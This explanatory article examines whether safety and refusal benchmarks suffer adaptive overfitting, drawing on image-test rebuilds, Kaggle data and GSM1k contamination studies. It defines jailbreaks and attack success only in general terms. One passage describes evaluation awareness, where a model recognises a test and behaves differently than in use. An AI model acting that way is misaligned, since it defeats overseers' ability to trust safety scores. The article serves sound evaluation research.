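# Is there measurable adaptive overfitting in long-used safety and refusal benchmarks?

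## What is adaptive overfitting, and how would it show in a safety score?

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a scoring rule that tests whether a language model declines harmful requests, declines them even when they are disguised, or answers honestly. Many are public, and developers and researchers run the same ones on model after model for years. Adaptive overfitting is the inflation of a test score that results from choosing or adjusting models based on earlier scores on the same test. A model with an inflated score looks safer on the benchmark's prompts than it would on other prompts of the same kind.

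The worry about adaptive overfitting is older than language models. It began with tests of ability, such as recognising objects in photographs, where it proved mostly unfounded. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt two famous image tests from scratch in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, and every model scored lower, but not in the pattern that adaptive overfitting would produce. Whether refusal tests behave the same way is an open question, and answering it requires knowing what that pattern is.

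### What a test set is for

Developers want to know how a model will do on cases it has never seen, but they can't test every case, so they test a sample. A safety benchmark is a sample of a few hundred harmful requests from the pool of all those that the same writing procedure could have produced. As long as those few hundred played no part in making the model, the share it refuses is a fair estimate of the share it would refuse across the whole pool.

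The textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes the ideal as testing models on a fresh sample. Fresh samples are expensive, so practitioners usually split their data once, train on one part and test repeatedly on the other. Popular test sets are used for tens of thousands of evaluations.

Adaptive overfitting can start when a developer uses the same test a second time. The developer tests a version of the model, changes something, and keeps the change if the score goes up. Some changes make the model better across the pool, while others only raise its score on the items that happen to be in the test. If a suite of 100 prompts includes five about picking locks, a version that refuses anything containing the word "lock" can gain up to five points without being any more careful about other requests. The developer can't distinguish the two kinds of change by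 score alone, and so keeps both. By the hundredth version, there are ninety-nine earlier scores to learn from. Hardt and Recht quote a 1973 textbook by Duda and Hart that called this "training on the testing data" and remarked that it "often escapes attention until new test samples are obtained".

Picking the best of many tries inflates the winner's score, even when no try draws on earlier scores. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) illustrates this with a cartoon about jelly beans, in which testing enough colours for a link with acne means one will pass the usual threshold for significance by luck. A blog post, *train test split* (2025), measures the effect in a toy setting. The experiment trained a simple classifier with 24 different settings, scored each on the same 100 test items, kept the best, and then measured the winner's real accuracy on 10,000 new items from the same source. Over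 600 repetitions, the test score overstated the real accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on average, a small gap from a modest number of tries.

The same kind of luck affects live leaderboards. Chatbot Arena is a site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) submitted one model to it twice under different names and got ratings of 1052 and 1069. Each rating had a margin of about 20 points either way, so the difference is noise, yet four other models ranked between the two copies. A company that may publish the better of two such results gains 17 points without improving its model, and Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta before one release. LMArena, which runs the site, objected. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 private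 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in. That defence may well hold for Chatbot Arena, but it doesn't apply to a fixed list of prompts, where no new data comes in to correct a lucky score.

### Refusal, attack success and over-refusal

The refusal rate, one of three scores that recur throughout the safety literature, is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. For example, a model's refusal to write a letter that would trick an elderly neighbour into handing over her house keys counts towards the rate.

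The attack success rate, by contrast, is the share of harmful requests, often disguised, that a model fulfils. For example, if someone asks for the same letter as a prop for a school play and the model writes one that would work on a real neighbour, the attack has succeeded. Researchers call such a disguise a jailbreak.

Over-refusal is declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a model might refuse to tell a cook how long to beat egg whites because "beat" can also describe violence. *XSTest* (2023) is a set of prompts built to detect this behaviour, and *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) defines the over-refusal rate as the fraction of benign prompts that receive a refusal or an unhelpful reply. This measure is needed alongside the refusal rate on harmful prompts, because a model that declined everything would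 score perfectly on the latter.

A grader, often another model, decides whether a reply counts as a refusal. One example is a guard model, a separate classifier that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. Developers can tune towards the grader's quirks as easily as towards the prompts, and new prompts scored by the same grader would not reveal tuning towards the grader.

Safety suites are also small. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), a paper on reducing over-refusal, measures attack success on JailbreakBench, which has 100 harmful behaviours, and SORRY-Bench, from which it takes 450 base requests. On 100 prompts, a model that would refuse 90% of the pool can easily score anywhere from 84% to 96% by chance. On 450, the range is still nearly three points either side. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that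 only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Noise of this size makes a drop harder to detect. It also lets selection inflate scores more, because the more scores vary by chance, the more there is to gain by keeping the highest.

### Taking a drop apart

Suppose researchers write a new suite by the old recipe and a model does worse on it. Recht and colleagues split the difference into three parts. They worked with error rates; in refusal rates, where higher is better, the same identity reads:

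old score − new score = (old score − old pool) + (old pool − new pool) + (new pool − new score)

"Old pool" is the refusal rate the model would have on everything the original procedure could have produced, and "new pool" is the same rate for the new procedure.

A hypothetical model refuses 96% of the old suite and 84% of the new one, a drop of 12 points. It would refuse 91% of the old pool and 85% of the new pool, though we couldn't observe these rates in practice.

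- The **adaptivity gap** is 96 − 91 = 5 points. It measures how far the old suite flatters the model compared with the pool the suite came from.
- The **distribution gap** is 91 − 85 = 6 points. The new authors meant to follow the old recipe but wrote somewhat trickier prompts, and the model would have done worse on those whether or not anyone had ever tuned it. The general name for such a difference in kind between old and new items is distribution shift.
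- The remaining 85 − 84 = 1 point is **sampling error**, the luck of which prompts ended up in the new suite. Recht and colleagues call it the generalization gap.

The adaptivity gap can reflect chance as well as adaptivity. A model that nobody tuned against the old suite could still score above its pool rate there because the prompts originally drawn happened to be easier for it. Recht and colleagues could disregard chance because their new ImageNet test had 10,000 images, which keeps sampling error to about one point. With a few hundred prompts, some of those 5 points might be due to chance.

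A worse difficulty is that researchers see only the two scores, 96 and 84. Any split of the 12-point gap between adaptation and trickier prompts fits those scores equally well, and testing a single model more carefully won't show which split is right.

### The pattern across many models

Recht and colleagues got around this problem by scoring many models on both tests and looking at how the drop varied among them. They assumed that later models carry more adaptive overfitting because they have been through more rounds of tuning against the old test. The invented refusal rates below show what each cause would do on its own.

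| Model | Old test | New test, if the prompts are merely harder | New test, if only adaptive overfitting is at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (least tuned on the old test) | 60 | 48 | 58 |
| B | 70 | 59 | 65 |
| C | 80 | 70 | 69 |
| D (most tuned) | 90 | 81 | 70 |

Harder prompts lower every model's score but leave the ranking unchanged, and each ten points gained on the old test correspond to eleven on the new one. Under adaptive overfitting, later gains on the old test carry over less. The ten points between models A and B become seven on the new test, the ten between B and C become four, and the ten between C and D become one. Model D therefore scores 20 points lower on the new test than on the old, while A scores only 2 points lower. On a plot of new scores against old ones, distribution shift typically gives a straight line about as steep as the diagonal or steeper, and adaptive overfitting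 gives a curve that flattens towards the right.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why scores shift so regularly between the old and new tests, which they present as an illustration and not as the true explanation. In it, every item has a difficulty, every AI model has a skill, and the chance of success depends on skill minus difficulty. If difficulties follow a bell curve, the old and new scores fall on a straight line when plotted on the probit scale, which stretches differences near 0 and 100 percent. The slope of the line is √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1), where σ₁ and σ₂ measure how widely difficulty varies within the old and the new test.

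If the new refusal prompts are harder but no more varied, the line has slope 1 on the probit scale, and the best models lose the fewest percentage points. A shift that takes one model from 90% to 72% takes another from 99% only to 95%. Overfitting has the opposite effect, which helps distinguish the two. But if the new suite is more varied than the old one, for example because it mixes blunt requests with elaborately disguised ones, the slope falls below 1 even without adaptation. A shallow slope therefore raises suspicion of overfitting but doesn't establish it. Stronger evidence would be that the models tuned most against the old suite fall below the line that the others form. A high refusal rate is a poor measure of such tuning, since a cautious model may come from a developer who never looked at that suite.

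Adaptive overfitting can also occur without this signature. When a benchmark is saturated, meaning most models score near the maximum, there is little variation from which to estimate a slope. If every model refuses between 97 and 99 of 100 prompts, their scores differ by at most two prompts. Recht and colleagues also concede that adaptation might cause about the same drop in every model's score, which would look exactly like a distribution shift on the plot. They write that detecting this would probably require new items truly drawn from the same source as the old ones. A held-out set, meaning test items kept from developers, would meet this requirement if it were drawn at random from the same pool as the public items, because the distribution gap would then be zero by construction. Kaggle's machine-learning competitions come close to this design, with a public leaderboard during the contest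 and a separate secret test set for the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, used over a hundred of these competitions to study test-set reuse.

### Four faults that share a name

The word "overfitting" is used for at least four different faults in a safety score, and a fresh replication (a new test set built by the original procedure and scored in the original way) would catch only some of them. *XSTest*, for example, attributes over-refusal to "lexical overfitting", meaning that models react too strongly to certain words, which does not involve repeated testing.

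Adaptive overfitting, in the strict sense, means using repeated scores on the same test to choose what to keep. It can happen even if no test prompt enters the training data. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of AI agents that take shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, describes the information as coming through the evaluator when someone repeatedly queries the same held-out items. The inflated part of the score disappears on a fresh replication of the test.

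Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), a single copy of a mathematics test in the training data was enough to bring models' error below the lowest level that, by the usual extrapolation, clean data would allow with any amount of computing power. The models were tiny by current standards, at most 344 million parameters, and the test had checkable answers, so the size of the effect on a refusal suite is unknown. Scores inflated by contamination fall on fresh prompts just as scores inflated by selection do, and Recht and colleagues' adaptivity gap includes both effects. Telling them apart requires knowing the model's history, because contamination can inflate the score of a model whose makers never looked at the benchmark, if their web crawl happened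 to pick it up, and selection can inflate a score even when the training data is clean. It is also hard to prove that training data is clean. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, advises treating "no contamination detected" as a statement about the detection method and the access the auditors had.

Developers may also train deliberately on the same kind of prompt without using the test items themselves. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 language models and found that those trained after November 2023 beat older ones of equal training compute by 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and by 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When they gave every model the same extra practice on such tasks, the difference nearly disappeared. Memorised questions were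 probably not the reason, because on two other tests the newer models had no lead until the researchers recast the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format, which produced a similar lead. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider such training acceptable or at least unavoidable, but *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) calls it "biased overtraining" and lists it with contamination as a source of overestimated scores. The safety equivalent would be a developer who trains a model to refuse thousands of blunt one-sentence requests because the popular suites consist of them. The model's score would hold up on a fresh replication of those suites, since it would contain the same kind of request.

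The last fault is that the test never measured the intended trait. Such a test lacks what psychologists call construct validity, which Bean and colleagues define as the degree to which a score supports claims about what it is supposed to measure. They give "harmlessness" as an example of a concept with no agreed definition, which makes validity hard to establish for safety tests. A suite in which every harmful prompt contains an alarming word mostly measures sensitivity to alarming words, and a faithful copy of the suite will do the same. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, can cause a similar failure. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, warns that if a model recognises a test and acts on that knowledge, its behaviour in the test could stop reflecting its behaviour in use. If new prompts look as much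 like a test as the old ones did, such a model will refuse them just as reliably, and the two scores will agree.

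## What happened when old test sets were rebuilt?

By 2019, researchers had been competing on the same two image tests, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost ten years. CIFAR-10 consists of tiny pictures in ten categories, and ImageNet of larger photographs in a thousand. Recht and colleagues chose to rebuild them because developers had tuned so many models against them and the original builders had documented their procedures well enough for others to repeat.

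### New photographs by the old recipe

For CIFAR-10, the team drew new pictures from Tiny Images, the larger collection that the originals came from, using the same search keywords. Two graduate students on the team labelled them, a job that paid students had done for the first version. For ImageNet, the team searched the photo site Flickr again, considered only images uploaded in a similar period, and hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to pick out the correct ones under closely matching instructions. They then tested more than 30 models on 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images and more than 65 models on 10,000 new ImageNet images. The models ranged from methods older than modern neural networks to the best of the time.

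Every model lost accuracy on the rebuilt test sets, 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The leading ImageNet model's top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the model's five best guesses, fell from 96% to 90%, a drop equal to about five years of progress. A researcher who had tested only that model might well have blamed the drop on overfitting.

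The whole panel pointed elsewhere. The ranking hardly changed, and straight lines fitted the scores well:

- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7
- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A 10-point gain on the old CIFAR-10 test corresponded to a gain of about 17 points on the new one, whereas adaptive overfitting should have made the new gain smaller than 10. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% on the old test to 95.5% on the new one, while an old method based on random features fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. The CIFAR-10 result is more informative than the ImageNet result because CIFAR-10 models take little compute to train and had probably been tuned more, yet each point gained on the old test corresponded to a larger gain on the new test for CIFAR-10 than for ImageNet.

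Recht and colleagues traced much of the drop in ImageNet scores to how people had chosen the pictures. They knew what share of workers had picked each candidate photograph as an example of its category, and they used this share to build three test sets from the same candidates. On the set closest to the original, where workers had picked the average image 73% of the time, models scored about 12 points lower than on the old test. When the team kept only images that at least 70% of workers had picked, the drop shrank to 3 points. On the set of the most frequently picked images, models scored 2 points higher than on the original. All three sets contained only correctly labelled pictures. Anyone rebuilding a refusal suite would similarly have to choose whether to include borderline requests or only those that every reviewer calls harmful.

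Adaptation could lower every model's score on the rebuilt test by about the same amount without changing the slope, so the slope alone can't rule it out. Unused items from the original data collection could be used to check for this, but Recht and colleagues knew of none for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

### Items left over from the original pool

A reserve of unused test digits did exist for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in use since 1994. Its creators prepared 60,000 test digits but distributed only 10,000. The other 50,000 went missing and played no part in the next 25 years of published results. Yadav and Bottou (2019) recovered them in *Cold Case*. They worked from some old code and a two-paragraph description of the original image processing, compared each attempt with the published training digits, and adjusted the procedure until the images matched almost pixel for pixel.

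LeNet-5, a neural network, misread 0.82% of the official test digits and 0.81% of the reconstructed copies of them, so the reconstruction barely affected its error rate. On the 50,000 recovered digits, it misread 1.08%. The other methods also did slightly worse on the recovered digits. The error rate rose from 1.61% to 2.02% for a simple network with one hidden layer, and from 0.24% to 0.32% for the best model in the study. That model was still the best on the recovered digits, and the rest ranked in almost the same order as before.

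These differences are less than half a percentage point, though the relative rise in errors is often a quarter or more. Adaptation may not be the cause. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a digit by looking up the three most similar training digits and has very little to tune, saw its error rate rise from 2.95% to 3.19%, about the same increase in points as LeNet-5. The released digits may have been a little easier. Nearly half came from just 48 employees of the US Census Bureau, whose writing was comparatively clean, so they were not quite a random draw. Yadav and Bottou concluded that the wearing out of test sets is real "but is far less severe than feared".

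Kaggle competitions have a cleaner design, and there are far more of them. The organisers randomly split each test set into a public and a private part, and contestants don't know which items are in which, so the difference between the two scores directly estimates the adaptivity gap. Roelofs and colleagues examined 120 classification competitions. Each had at least 1,000 submissions, and the busiest had more than 35,000.

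Thirty-four of these contests used plain accuracy as the score. In most of them, the average difference between public and private accuracy was within two points, and these differences centred on zero. Five had larger gaps. In one, the organisers confirmed that the split was not properly random. The other four had very little test data: one had a public part of 90 items, two had private parts of 100 and 209, and one drew all its brain recordings from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues treated all five as outliers and suggested that 10,000 items is a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting. A refusal suite with 100 or 450 prompts is far below that minimum and closer in size to the small outliers.

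They also looked separately at the top tenth of entries, which had presumably been through the most selection. In one of the four busiest contests, these entries scored about a point higher on the public part than on the private part. In another, they did better on the private part. The top entries' gaps between public and private scores were larger than chance would easily explain, and larger than the gaps for each team's first entry. Some overfitting probably occurred, but it was small.

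This result surprised even specialists, and *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper, says its authors were "deeply surprised" by it. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a history of the platform, draws the opposite lesson and warns that contestants can easily adapt to a public leaderboard. But half of the contests it displays are those with the largest average gaps, so they show how bad the problem can get but are a poor guide to how common it is.

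### Tuning on the test set on purpose

In the Kaggle data, nobody knows how much any contestant tuned. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, removed that uncertainty by committing the textbook sin themselves under controlled conditions. Their experiment at Delft University of Technology concerns hyperparameters, the settings that a developer fixes before training, such as how fast a model learns. Each run had four steps:

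1. Divide the data afresh into a training set, a validation set for choosing settings, and a test set.
2. Draw 30 random combinations of settings and train a model with each.
3. Pick the model that does best on the validation set, as the textbooks advise, and separately the one that does best on the test set.
4. Compare the test scores of the two picks. The difference is the inflation due to choosing on the test set.

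The team did 30 such runs for each of eight model designs on each of five benchmarks, training 36,000 models in total. Two benchmarks were CIFAR-10 and MNIST-1D, a simplified version of the digits task. The other three were language tasks that test whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC), whether one sentence follows from another (RTE) and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA).

| Benchmark | Runs with no gap | Mean gap, by model design (points) | Designs with a mean gap below run-to-run noise |
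|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 41.2% | 0.72 to 1.56 | 8 of 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.3% | 0.08 to 0.18 | 8 of 8 |
| MRPC | 12.9% | 0.99 to 1.58 | 4 of 8 |
| RTE | 25.8% | 1.26 to 2.81 | 7 of 8 |
| CoLA | 20.0% | 0.20 to 0.85 | 8 of 8 |

In the runs with no gap, both rules nearly always picked the same model. An honestly tuned model's score varies when the whole procedure is repeated with new splits and new random starting points. The mean gap was smaller than this variation for 20 of the 24 pairs of design and benchmark in the main experiments (MNIST-1D, CIFAR-10 and MRPC), and for 15 of the 16 pairs involving RTE and CoLA.

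Fregonara and colleagues found the gap statistically significant on all 40 pairs. The size of the gap matters more than its significance, because a rule that can see the test scores can never pick a model with a lower one, so the gap is zero or positive by construction. Rankings were as stable as in the earlier replications. Choosing on the test set did not change the top design on any benchmark, and it left the full order of the eight designs unchanged on three. On MRPC and CoLA, one pair of neighbours swapped places, and in both cases their scores had differed by much less than the noise.

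The team also ran the selected CIFAR-10 models on the 2,000 images that Recht and colleagues had collected. The models chosen using the test set had no advantage beyond noise on these images, as one would expect if their earlier lead was only luck with particular items. A larger search, with 100 combinations of settings instead of 30 and bigger data splits, left the number of runs with no gap almost unchanged, at 16 of 30 compared with 17 before.

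In these results, using the test set to make choices raised all designs' scores by roughly similar amounts. The ImageNet argument can't rule out this kind of overfitting because it doesn't show up in the slope. On CIFAR-10, however, the increase was less than 0.2 points, while models scored 3 to 15 points lower on the rebuilt test than on the original.

This reassurance may not extend to safety and refusal benchmarks. Random search tries each combination without learning from earlier scores, whereas a developer can study the failures on a test and fix them one by one. Each run also covers one search by one team, while many teams make choices using a published benchmark over years. Fregonara and colleagues note both limits. The largest gaps also appeared on RTE, whose test portions had only about 509 items, making it the closest of the five benchmarks in size to a refusal suite.

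### New arithmetic problems for language models

Language models are trained largely on data from the web, where popular tests circulate, which was only a minor problem for image classifiers. OpenAI released the school mathematics test GSM8K in 2021, and for several years developers routinely quoted scores on it as a measure of reasoning. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) modelled their replication of GSM8K on the ImageNet study. Their employer, the data company Scale AI, paid about $180,000 for people to write new problems without help from any language model. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to write a new one that needed a set number of steps. Other workers solved every problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem on which the answers disagreed. The final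 test, GSM1k, contains 1,205 of the 2,108 problems drafted.

Zhang and colleagues took unusual care to check that the new problems matched the old ones. When people were shown four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, human solvers finished an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier. The team kept the new set private to prevent it from leaking too.

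The table below shows some of their results. The last column repeats the comparison using a different prompt, with worked examples from outside GSM8K. The gaps come from unrounded scores.

| Model | GSM8K (%) | GSM1k (%) | Gap (points) | Gap with the other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
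| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Phi-3 Medium (128k) | 86.9 | 82.5 | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7 | 89.2 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 | −0.6 |

Almost every size and version of Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models scored lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families did so to a lesser extent. The strongest models of mid-2024, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored about the same on both tests. Several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard did much worse on the new problems, which Zhang and colleagues took as a sign that their makers had focused on raising their GSM8K scores. Unlike in the ImageNet result, some models fall clearly below the line that the others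 form, and these models are grouped by family.

Gaps for individual models are less reliable than the pattern across model families. For a model that solves about half the problems, chance alone can produce a gap of nearly four points. Changing the prompt roughly halved the gap for Phi-2, eliminated it for Phi-3 Medium, and created one for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Zhang and colleagues say the most affected families stayed broadly the same.

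Zhang and colleagues then looked for the cause by measuring the probability each model assigned to the exact text of the GSM8K test. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.36, which suggests that some had memorised part of the test. But Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps and assigned the text a relatively low probability, and the Llemma models had hardly any gap even though their published training data contains a few GSM8K problems. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some developers had collected training data resembling the benchmark, or had saved many versions of a model during training and kept the one with the best GSM8K score. Only selecting versions by their GSM8K score is adaptive overfitting in the strict sense, and the data don't show how much it contributed.

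Later studies mostly strengthen the case for memorisation in particular models:

- *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 new versions of the set. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the originals lay above the centre of the scores on the new versions. All 25 answered the same 100 originals, however, so the originals being slightly easier would produce this too.
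- *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) compared original problems with near-copies containing slightly different numbers. Gemma 2 2B made more errors of logic on the copies, by 6 percentage points, and GPT-4o by about 1. Phi-3 Mini made 2 points *fewer*, although it belongs to a family that Zhang and colleagues had found overfitted.
- *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used GSM1k to investigate suspiciously good scores from the SDAR-Chat models, which dropped by 2 to 7 points.
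- *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) applied a contamination detector to four small open models. It gave a warning on between 21% and 78% of GSM8K problems, depending on the model. When the researchers kept the problems but redefined the arithmetic operators, which made text that no model could have seen before, the warnings disappeared entirely.

The last of these is the most direct evidence that the wording itself had leaked, but it doesn't settle what caused the gaps on GSM1k. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that an imperfect match between the two sets would also explain them, as would models' reliance on GSM8K's surface conventions. It proposes testing whether superficial features alone are enough to tell old problems from new. *EvalSafetyGap* reads the GSM1k result as a concern about exposure in the models tested, without treating contamination as the only explanation.

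The absence of a gap doesn't prove that a model never saw the test, either. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and Zhang and colleagues consider it unlikely that the company cleaned the data for that model alone. They think it more likely that the strongest models had learned to reason well enough for a leak not to matter. A model may also have seen the test and forgotten it. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) planted test questions in the training data of small models. Including twelve copies of each question raised accuracy on those questions by 18 points when a model was trained on twice the standard amount of text for its size. At fifteen times the standard amount, the advantage was indistinguishable from noise.

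### A hidden half from the start

GSM1k had to imitate a test that had been public for years. A benchmark's creators can avoid this problem by withholding some items from the start. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) did this at Meta with *GIM*, a set of 820 reasoning problems, of which they published 615 and kept 205 private. They scored 22 models, many at several levels of "thinking" effort, for a total of 47 configurations.

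Scores on the public problems correlate with scores on the private ones at about 0.97, and no model does systematically better on the public part. All 820 problems were still private when the models took the test, so neither contamination nor tuning could have affected the scores. The result is a useful baseline, but it doesn't show that publication does no harm.

The baseline shows how far scores on two parts of one benchmark can differ by chance alone. A configuration's public and private scores typically differed by 0.13 units on GIM's ability scale. For about one in twenty, the difference exceeded 0.45 units, a sizeable share of the roughly 3 units that the 47 configurations span, even though none had been exposed to the problems. Patel and colleagues plan to flag any future model whose two scores differ by more than twice the statistical error of the difference. If models released after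 August 2026 start scoring higher on the 615 public problems than on the private ones, the baseline will make it hard to attribute the gap to a mismatch between the two parts. Zhang and colleagues had no such record of how GSM8K and GSM1k compared before GSM8K became public.

### Same recipe, many models

In each replication, researchers obtain new items by the original procedure, or from the original pool if any are left, and score a large panel of models on old and new items under identical conditions. They then compare each model with the rest of the panel instead of with its own old score, because the panel's results show how hard the new test is. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the human solvers all did slightly better on GSM1k than on GSM8K. If the new problems are a little easier, a model that scores the same on both tests has done worse than expected.

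A panel of models works best when it includes controls that could not have adapted to the old test but are reasonably good at the task. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which they considered too old to have seen GSM8K, and found little difference between their scores on the old and new tests. These are weak controls because the largest version of GPT-2 solved fewer than 1% of the problems in either test, so its score could hardly have been lower on the new one.

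Rebuilding a test set also requires keeping the evaluation procedure the same. Replacing the worked examples in the prompt changed several of the GSM1k gaps by three points or more. Researchers replicating a refusal suite would therefore have to keep the original grader, the original instructions to the model, and the original rules for writing prompts.

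## Why did reuse do so little damage, and do the reasons hold for refusal tests?

The rebuilt image tests and Kaggle's private scores showed little adaptive overfitting, although statistical theory permits a great deal of it. Researchers have proposed several explanations, all developed for tests such as ImageNet. These explanations apply only partly to refusal suites, because every item in a refusal suite has the same right answer, which isn't true of image tests.

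### What the theory permits

In the simplest case, someone fixes all the models before seeing any score. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard bound for it. If k models take a test of n randomly drawn items, the chance that any of their scores is off by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). Setting this chance equal to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

The table shows ε in percentage points for δ = 0.05, which means that all the scores lie within ε of their true values with at least 95% probability. AdvBench is a widely used list of harmful requests.

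| Test | Items | 1 model | 1,000 models | 1,000,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 50,000 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| AdvBench | 520 | 6.0 | 10.1 | 13.0 |
| A suite the size of JailbreakBench | 100 | 13.6 | 23.0 | 29.6 |

The margin of error depends on the number of models only through a logarithm, so testing a thousand times as many models adds little to it. The number of test items matters far more. With 1,000 models, the margin is about 1 point on ImageNet, 10 on AdvBench and 23 on a suite of 100 prompts.

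The guarantee lapses once developers use earlier scores to choose the next model. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, pointed out that a single round of such feedback can be enough to make a test score badly wrong. Hardt and Recht give a recipe for doing this on a test of yes/no questions:

1. Submit k sheets of random answers.
2. Keep the sheets that score above 50%.
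3. Answer each question by a majority vote of the sheets you kept.

With 100 questions and 100 random sheets, the final sheet scores about 70%, though it would get only 50% on new questions. Each surviving sheet matches the answer key slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The inflation grows like √(k/n), where k is the number of random sheets and n is the number of questions.

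Adaptive developers can't do much worse than this. A test of n items has only n + 1 possible scores, and a developer with a fixed strategy responds to each in a fixed way. The possible histories of k tests therefore contain at most (n + 1)^k models, and the strategy determines all of them before anyone draws the test items. The bound for fixed models then applies to all of them, with (n + 1)^k in place of k. The logarithm of that number is k·ln(n + 1), so the worst case grows like √(k·ln(n + 1)/n).

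Ignoring constant factors, √(k/n) for 1,000 rounds is 14 points on ImageNet and more than 100 on AdvBench, so worst-case theory guarantees nothing for a refusal suite. It also predicts actual overfitting poorly. Dwork and colleagues cited Kaggle competitions as clear evidence of overfitting to a reused test, but five years later Roelofs and colleagues found very little of it in most contests.

Both formulas are especially pessimistic for scores near 0 or 100%, where most refusal rates lie, because they assume the largest possible variation, that of a model that succeeds half the time. On 520 prompts, the standard error of a refusal rate is 2.2 points for a model that refuses half the pool but only 0.6 points for one that refuses 98%. A score also can't overstate a true rate of 98% by more than 2 points. On ImageNet, for example, the formula above guarantees with 95% confidence that every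 score is within 1 point of the model's true accuracy for up to about 550 fixed models. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) calculated the exact probabilities for models with 75.6% accuracy and found that the same guarantee holds for up to 257,397 models.

A small error in a score is less reassuring for safety tests than for image recognition. A model that fulfils 2% of harmful requests will get a perfect score on 100 prompts by luck about one time in eight. That score is off by only 2 points, but the error equals the model's entire failure rate.

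### Models that fail on the same items

Suppose 1,000 models would each refuse 90% of the prompts in the pool, and their failures are independent. On a suite of 100 prompts, the best model would probably score 98 or more by luck alone. If all 1,000 failed on exactly the same prompts, they would have the same score, and picking the best would gain nothing.

Image classifiers make many of the same mistakes. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were typically both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% that independent mistakes would have produced. All 66 were right on 27.8% of the images and all were wrong on 4.7%. When mistakes overlap this much, testing another model adds little chance of a high score by luck. They calculated that the similarity allows roughly four times as many models to be tested on the same images, and up to 100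 million under a stronger assumption about how the mistakes overlap.

Models produced by tuning also tend to make the same mistakes. In an automated search for CIFAR-10 designs, 20 randomly selected models averaged 96.8% accuracy and agreed on 97.5% of images, compared with the roughly 94% expected if their mistakes were independent. Fregonara and colleagues give a related explanation for the small gaps in their experiment: when one combination of settings clearly outperforms the rest, selection leaves little room for overfitting.

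Models may well resemble one another in which prompts they refuse, too. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on over-refusal, finds that training a model to refuse some toxic prompts makes it more likely to refuse others, because the model represents them similarly. Models trained on similar examples should therefore refuse similar prompts. But Mania and colleagues left open whether the pattern extends beyond images, and high agreement between refusing models would be weak evidence that it does. Two models that each refuse 95% of prompts would agree on more than 90% of them even if their failures were independent.

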